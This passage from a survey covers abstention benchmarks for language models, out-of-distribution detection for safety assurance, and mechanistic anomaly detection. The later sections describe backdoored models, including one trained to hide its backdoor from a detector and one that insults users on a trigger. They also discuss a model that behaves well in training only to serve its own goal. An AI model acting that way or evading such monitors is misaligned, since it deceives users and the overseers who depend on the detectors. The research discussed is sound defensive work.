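| Non-existent concepts | a term that nobody has ever used | novelty detection | no |
| Unanswerable questions | a question with a false premise or missing facts | none | yes |
| Abstention | any of the above, or a likely error | several | no, it is an umbrella |
| Hallucination detection | false or unsupported statements in the output | failure detection | partly |

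Out-of-scope intent detection is the clearest case. A bank's chatbot may support "block my card" and "show my balance", which are its known classes, and it should detect that a question about the weather is neither. *EARS* (2026) addresses a similar need in multi-agent systems, where an agent should decline a request it doesn't support.

In absent answer detection, a question's answer options serve as the class names that a CLIP user would type. Removing the correct option turns a known input into an unknown one. The only difference is that the list changes with every question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models this way on questions about Arctic science. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, with an average of 5.05. The increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and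 Claude Fable 5.1.

The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the correct option was present, from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Used to detect missing answers, ChatGPT Astra catches about 74% of the altered questions but raises a false alarm on 63% of the intact ones. This single operating point corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, close to chance. Some of the false alarms may be on questions the model would have got wrong, and a failure test would count those abstentions as correct. The benchmark for unsolvable problem detection guards against indiscriminate abstention by scoring questions in pairs. A model gets credit only if it answers the original correctly and withholds an answer to the altered version.

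A question and a picture can each be ordinary but not belong together, just as the $1 Apple share price is an anomaly only on the wrong date.

### Concepts that do not exist

The closest thing to novelty detection in language models is a test with invented terms and names. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real ones into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those with no match in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If a model gives any information about one of them, the answer counts as a hallucination.

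Six widely used open models did this for 16.2% of the prompts that asked whether the concept exists and 33.4% of those that asked what it means. The overall rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate may partly reflect general caution. Some invented concepts can also be interpreted from their parts. "Levamisole dermatitis" joins a drug to an inflammation of the skin, and it is reasonable to say what such a phrase would mean.

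A subject can also be new because it is more recent than the training data. *DeclineCraft* (2026) builds questions from web pages published after a cut-off date and treats the questions as unanswerable without those pages. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training ended before any of the pages appeared, still scored 19.8% accuracy on the questions without looking anything up. An unfamiliar input doesn't always produce an error, as the brightened CIFAR-10 images had already shown for classifiers.

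### AbstentionBench

"Abstention" names what the model does, not what is wrong with the question, so it can cover almost anything. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, and sorted them into six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since training;
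- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary fact; or
- the user's intention is unclear.

One of their examples is a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. Nothing about the question is unfamiliar, so a detector of novel inputs should accept it, but a definite answer would be a guess. Outdated answers are a separate problem that neither semantic shift nor covariate shift describes, because the question stays the same while its correct answer changes.

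Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. A model that never answered would have perfect recall, but the tested models' abstentions were usually justified.

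Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the facts from mathematics problems and left only the final question, and the reasoning models often made up the missing facts. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped models both with and without reasoning training. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but the Arctic results suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

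### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

One could still argue that all this is failure detection, since any direct answer to an unanswerable question is an error. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether one signal can find both kinds of failure. The study used five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each one, Wagner trained simple linear detectors on the probabilities the model gave to its own answers ("output confidence") and on its internal activations while it read the question ("hidden states"). These are the ranges of AUROC across the five models:

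| What the detector separates | Output confidence | Hidden states | Words of the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from wrong answers | 0.64–0.84 | 0.59–0.88 | not tested |
| Answerable from unanswerable questions | 0.54–0.67 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.87 |
| Sound from false premises, in real Reddit questions | 0.50–0.58 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.59 |

Output confidence detects wrong answers reasonably well but is nearly useless for detecting unanswerable questions. The hidden states look almost perfect in the second row, but a detector that only counts words scores 0.87 there, because the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources. Lee and Kang found the same error in image tests, where a detector learns to recognise the dataset. In the last row, all the questions come from one forum, and the hidden states still have an advantage, though a smaller one. *Answering the Unanswerable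 Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it is not.

Wagner also asked one model about invented countries, and its output confidence separated them from real countries with an AUROC of 0.90. The usual score can therefore work for an unfamiliar name but fail for a false premise about familiar things. This is the best reason to regard unanswerable questions as a new problem, because the detector has to check whether the question makes sense, not just whether its terms are familiar.

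With separate thresholds for answerability and confidence, an 8-billion-parameter model could give 75% of its correct answers while staying within set limits on both kinds of failure, compared with only 31% with a single confidence threshold. Systems in the 1990s similarly needed two rules, Chow's for ambiguous inputs and Bishop's for novel ones.

### Abstaining from likely errors

Much of the work on abstention, by contrast, addresses Chow's problem, but with longer answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests GPT-5 and other models on questions about images. In one condition, it treats a response as an abstention if the model's stated confidence is at or below a threshold, which is selective classification.

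The link to Chow's rule is even clearer in training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model a reward of 1 for a correct solution, 0 for an error and c for falling back, for instance by answering "I don't know". If an attempt succeeds with probability q, its expected reward is q, so the model should attempt the problem only when q > c. Chow's formula gives the same rule with a loss of 1 for an error and 1 − c for a rejection.

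Training on this reward directly often produced a model that always fell back, so Arora and colleagues maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The best policy under this objective still attempts every problem with q ≥ c. It attempts a harder problem with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q), which keeps the chance of an error at 1 − c. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The success rate was then at most 17.8%, so at least a third of the model's answers were still wrong. The result nevertheless suggests that the loss of abstention in reasoning models comes from rewarding only correct answers, and that a different reward can reverse much of it.

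Hallucination detection is also close to failure detection, because it judges the output rather than the input. A model can be right or wrong about both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Liu (2025), in *Towards Reliable Deep Foundation Models*, sees potential for using ideas from OOD detection to reduce object hallucination, in which a model describes something that isn't in the picture. But a long answer can mix true and false statements, so a single decision to accept or reject it isn't enough. Some definitions of hallucination also include statements that are true but unsupported. If a summary of a contract correctly names the capital of France but the contract never mentions it, a failure detector has no factual error to find, so a checker has to compare the summary with the contract.

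## What safety engineers and AI safety researchers took from this work, 2018 to 2026

Safety engineers need detectors because they have to show that a vehicle or an aircraft is acceptably safe before anyone uses it. AI safety researchers want them in order to notice when a capable model starts to behave in ways its developers did not foresee. Both groups borrowed from the older fields and added their own terms.

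### The conditions a system is approved for

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and its makers have argued that it is safe. For a self-driving car, it might specify a country, certain kinds of road and a maximum amount of rain. Engineers write down the ODD before they collect any data. The training distribution depends on the data they manage to collect, so it can differ from the ODD.

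Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to distinguish inputs outside a system's operational design domain (ODD) from inputs its network hasn't learned to handle. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain only a few pictures of it. The network may also fail to learn a European sign because of the settings its developers chose for training. In both European cases, the network can't be relied on even though the car is in conditions its makers have called safe.

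The opposite mismatch can also occur, for example if the makers trained the network on both day and night scenes but the car is approved only for daylight. A detector that compares a night scene with the training data will score it as familiar and raise no alarm, although the car has left its ODD. A light sensor would detect this better than any of the scores in the research literature.

At the highest level of automation, a car has to be able to drive anywhere. Its operational design domain (ODD) is therefore the whole world, and the car can never leave it, even though its training data still has gaps.

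### Detectors as evidence of safety

Hodge and colleagues adopt the "generalized" definition of OOD detection from Yang and colleagues' 2021 survey, because they think all five tasks it covers help to keep autonomous systems safe. They extend it slightly by also counting the sign that the network failed to learn as out of distribution for the model. Jaeger and colleagues would call detecting that case failure detection. The broad definition lets Hodge and colleagues list OpenMax, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and one-class methods in one table, sorted by the stage of development at which an engineer could use them.

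The evidence goes into a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in its ODD. Hodge and colleagues describe contributions at four stages:

- In the specification, engineers can set a measurable target for the detector, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate.
- During data collection, detectors can help to show which parts of the ODD the data miss and which examples are irrelevant or wrongly labelled.
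- During training and verification, they can find regions where the model is unreliable, so that engineers collect more data or narrow the ODD.
- In operation, they can flag strange inputs and slow drifts in the data, which may trigger a fallback or a call to a human operator.

Targets taken from research papers may be far too lax for the last stage. At the usual FPR95 threshold, a detector rejects 5% of known inputs. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a system that judged each picture separately would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour.

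Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat "in distribution" as meaning "safe". A system can cope with an unfamiliar scene, and a detector that is right 99% of the time can still miss a serious hazard. They also object that most research measures how unfamiliar data affects the machine-learning component, not the whole vehicle. Engineers in other domains still lack the standard baselines and datasets that image researchers have.

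Adopting the broad definition did not make the narrower terms consistent. In the part of the review on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, "semantic shift" means a change in how the environment behaves, such as a loss of tyre grip, rather than the appearance of a new class of object.

### What the aviation regulator calls it

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, lists "operational domain (OD)" and "operational design domain (ODD)" among the new concepts for data-driven AI in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies the two terms at different levels and uses "ODD" for the machine-learning part of a system, while Hodge and colleagues use it for the operating environment of the whole system. If a supplier promises that light rain is "within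 the ODD", the customer therefore has to ask which of these the supplier means. According to the 2026 paper, EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the machine-learning part.

The researchers' term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) reached aviation too. A 2021 report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft, has a section on it in the chapter on safety assessment. It has another on runtime monitoring and OOD detection for a system that spots other aircraft. The report came about five years after Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.

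### Anomaly detection as a safety problem

AI safety researchers changed their term for the problem within five years. The 2016 agenda on accidents called it "distributional change". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) called it "anomaly detection" and listed OOD detection, open-set detection and one-class learning as areas of research on it.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) compared future AI systems with nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators need early warning of hazards but stop paying attention if there are too many false alarms. It also proposed using detectors to catch misuse, since malicious users have a reason to try new strategies. Ordinary benchmarks don't test this because they use fixed sets of images, such as photos of house numbers, that don't change in response to the detector. The paper added that operators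 need help judging whether an anomaly is a nuisance or a danger, which a single score doesn't provide.

Hendrycks and colleagues put backdoors under a separate heading, "hidden model functionality". A backdoor is a behaviour secretly trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. In their example, a face-recognition system that guards a building admits anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery. A photograph of a stranger wearing an earring is not unusual, and neither is the output "admit". Only the reason the system admits the stranger is unusual, so a detector that looks only at inputs or outputs has little to go on.

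### Unusual causes of ordinary outputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual causes behind a model's output. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, introduced it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In the standard example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras, and the two predictions can look identical.

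The method starts from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond really stayed in place. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output for input x, such as whether it predicts a visible diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the detector should estimate how much of f(x*) − E[f] has the same causes as the variation within the trusted set. If other causes account for much of it, the detector flags the input.

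ARC acknowledges the resemblance to anomaly detection but notes that a model can process a strange input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in a strange way. The brightened CIFAR-10 pictures that a classifier still labels correctly may be examples of the first, and the stranger with the earring is an example of the second. ARC's larger hope is to catch a model that behaves well in training only because this serves some goal of its own, and that stops doing so once it is in use. Its good and bad behaviour would then have different causes. The whole plan depends on a definition of an "explanation" of a model's behaviour, and ARC did not yet have an adequate one. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

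### Old scores on internal activations

Experimenters can't wait for that definition, so they use substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named one kind of character, such as Alice, and by a faulty rule of thumb when it named another, such as Bob. They then trained detectors on easy "Alice" questions and tested whether the detectors could separate hard "Alice" questions from hard "Bob" ones, so a detector that only flagged difficult questions would fail.

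They write that many of their methods come from outlier detection. Two of the main scores are the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, a method from 2000 that compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. On the models' activations, these scores had average AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.85 for one model and 0.74 and 0.76 for the other. No detector worked for every model and task. Some were almost perfect on arithmetic, but many were close to chance on other subjects.

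In the original version of the test that Johnston and colleagues used, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. When they used 16 names of each kind, with different names for training and testing, detection got worse or did not improve on all but one of the datasets they compared. Image researchers know this problem well, and Lee and Kang's image detectors had similarly learned to recognise the dataset.

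### Attribution to trusted examples

The strongest recent results come from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They avoid activations altogether, because an attacker can train a model to keep its activations looking normal. Their method has four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the trained network by nudging its parameters at random while keeping them close to their trained values.
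2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, the loss measures how far the copy departs from the original network's answer.
3. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

Suppose that four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted picture of an airplane. On a new picture of an airplane, their losses are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. Each is 0.1 higher than before, so the correlation with the first set is 1. On a picture with a backdoor trigger, the losses are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the correlation with the first set is 0. Both pictures may get the label "airplane", but different parameters matter for each.

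Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. Their measure, the defence effectiveness rating, is

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean inputs + 1)/2,

so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The best version of the method that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. Both figures are optimistic, because they use the threshold that gave the highest rating, and a real defender who has no examples of the attack could not find it. When the attacker had tampered with only 0.1% of the training data, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

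On language models the gap was wider. One model responded with an insult if a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method detected these prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best older method. It also scored perfectly on a model trained to hide its backdoor, but that model was trained against a Mahalanobis detector, so the result doesn't show how well the new method would work against an attacker who knew about it. The new method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on a model with 2 billion parameters, while the older detectors take about 0.1 seconds.

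Keenan and colleagues then ran a modified version on the OpenOOD benchmark, which allows a direct comparison with the older field. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, one input at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Attribution, all inputs together | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
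| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

The method that did so well at detecting backdoors does worse than the ten-year-old softmax baseline at detecting near-OOD images. If an unfamiliar animal resembles a known one, the network probably processes both in much the same way, so there is no unusual cause to find. This suggests that mechanistic anomaly detection is a different task from OOD detection, not just a new name for it.

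Keenan and colleagues do draw on the older literatures. Besides borrowing scores, they build on influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to find observations with a large effect on a fitted model. Their "trusted set" is what novelty detection researchers call clean normal data. Their "offline" setting, in which the detector receives all the test inputs together, resembles outlier detection, except that the detector also has trusted examples.

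The terminology is already inconsistent. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses "mechanistic anomaly" for a change in the process that generates the data, and "measurement anomaly" for a false reading. An overheating boiler is a mechanistic anomaly, while a broken thermometer on the boiler is a measurement anomaly. Under these definitions, ARC's tampered camera would be a measurement anomaly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, uses "anomaly-based monitoring" for treating normal activations as a baseline and flagging harmful outputs as outliers.

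### Did the names delay safer systems?

The criticism of the separate vocabularies is that they delayed safer systems by hiding baselines, methods or failures. This causal claim requires much more than overlap between the fields. A useful result must have existed under one name, people working under another must have missed it because of the name, and some system must have become safe later as a result. If two groups invented the same method independently, that supports the first two conditions but not the third.

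Even a short delay could be harmful. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense that found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development.

Several kinds of evidence would bear on the claim:

- Citation studies could show whether researchers cite relevant work less often when it has a different name, compared with equally relevant work under their own.
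- Transfer times could show whether methods take longer to cross from one field to another than to spread within a field.
- Design records or accident reports could show that a team deployed a weak detector when a better one existed under a name it hadn't searched for.

There is some evidence of the second kind. Open-set researchers began using the maximum logit two years after it appeared in OOD detection, and it then improved their results on a standard test. But one example is weak evidence without a figure for how long methods usually take to spread, and nobody's safety depended on that test.

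The best evidence of a hidden failure comes from object detection, where OOD tests skip any unknown object that the detector doesn't box. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) attribute the "isolated research communities" in OOD and open-set object detection to differences in method and testing. Open-set researchers had formalised their version of the task by 2020, but the standard OOD benchmark, which followed in 2022, didn't include their measures. On one of its test sets, a detector trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images, so the published scores described only the other 41%. Several later papers used the benchmark before Montoya and colleagues brought in the open-set measures in 2025.

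This is good evidence that separate testing hid a failure from researchers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of different names, because the researchers who built the benchmark may have known the open-set work and preferred measures from image classification. We can also infer little from it about danger on the road, because the test images came from general photograph collections, and a driving system can safely ignore a plate of food.

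Guérin and colleagues found a similar split among runtime monitors, which have different names depending on whether their designers want to catch unfamiliar inputs or errors. By their account, the monitors work in the same way and only the tests differ. An engineer could therefore have found a suitable method under either name, but might have chosen the wrong one because of its published results.

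These examples concern papers and benchmarks. They don't follow a deployed system, so they leave the last step of the claim open.

### Other explanations

Progress may have been slow because the problem is hard, whatever it is called. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can succeed on every combination of known and unknown data. The newest methods also fit this explanation. Keenan and colleagues knew the OOD baselines, used a shared benchmark and tried a quite different idea, but they still could not beat the softmax score on near-OOD images. However, difficulty doesn't explain why a benchmark left out more than half of its images.

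Some of the worst failures also went unnoticed within a single field. ODIN's inventors tuned it on samples of the unknown data it was meant to detect, and OOD test sets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. Everyone involved called the task OOD detection, so sharing a name had not prevented either mistake.

Deployment requirements are another obstacle. An engineer has to set one threshold, keep false alarms rare, respond in time and show how an error affects the whole vehicle. Benchmarks in all five traditions mostly leave out these requirements. A detector that takes 12 seconds per prompt is too slow for a car, however high its AUROC. If these requirements held back adoption, merging the research fields would have given engineers more methods but not the evidence they lacked.

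Separate definitions may have helped in some places. Industrial inspectors define an anomaly as a departure from how a product should look, which let them build detectors for small scratches and dents. One such detector, DRÆM, did very well on factory defects in the OpenOOD comparison but much worse on open-set tests. If the field had judged every method by its average over all tasks, DRÆM might have looked mediocre and attracted little further work. This is a reason for inspectors to keep a separate definition and separate tests, though they can still use methods developed elsewhere.
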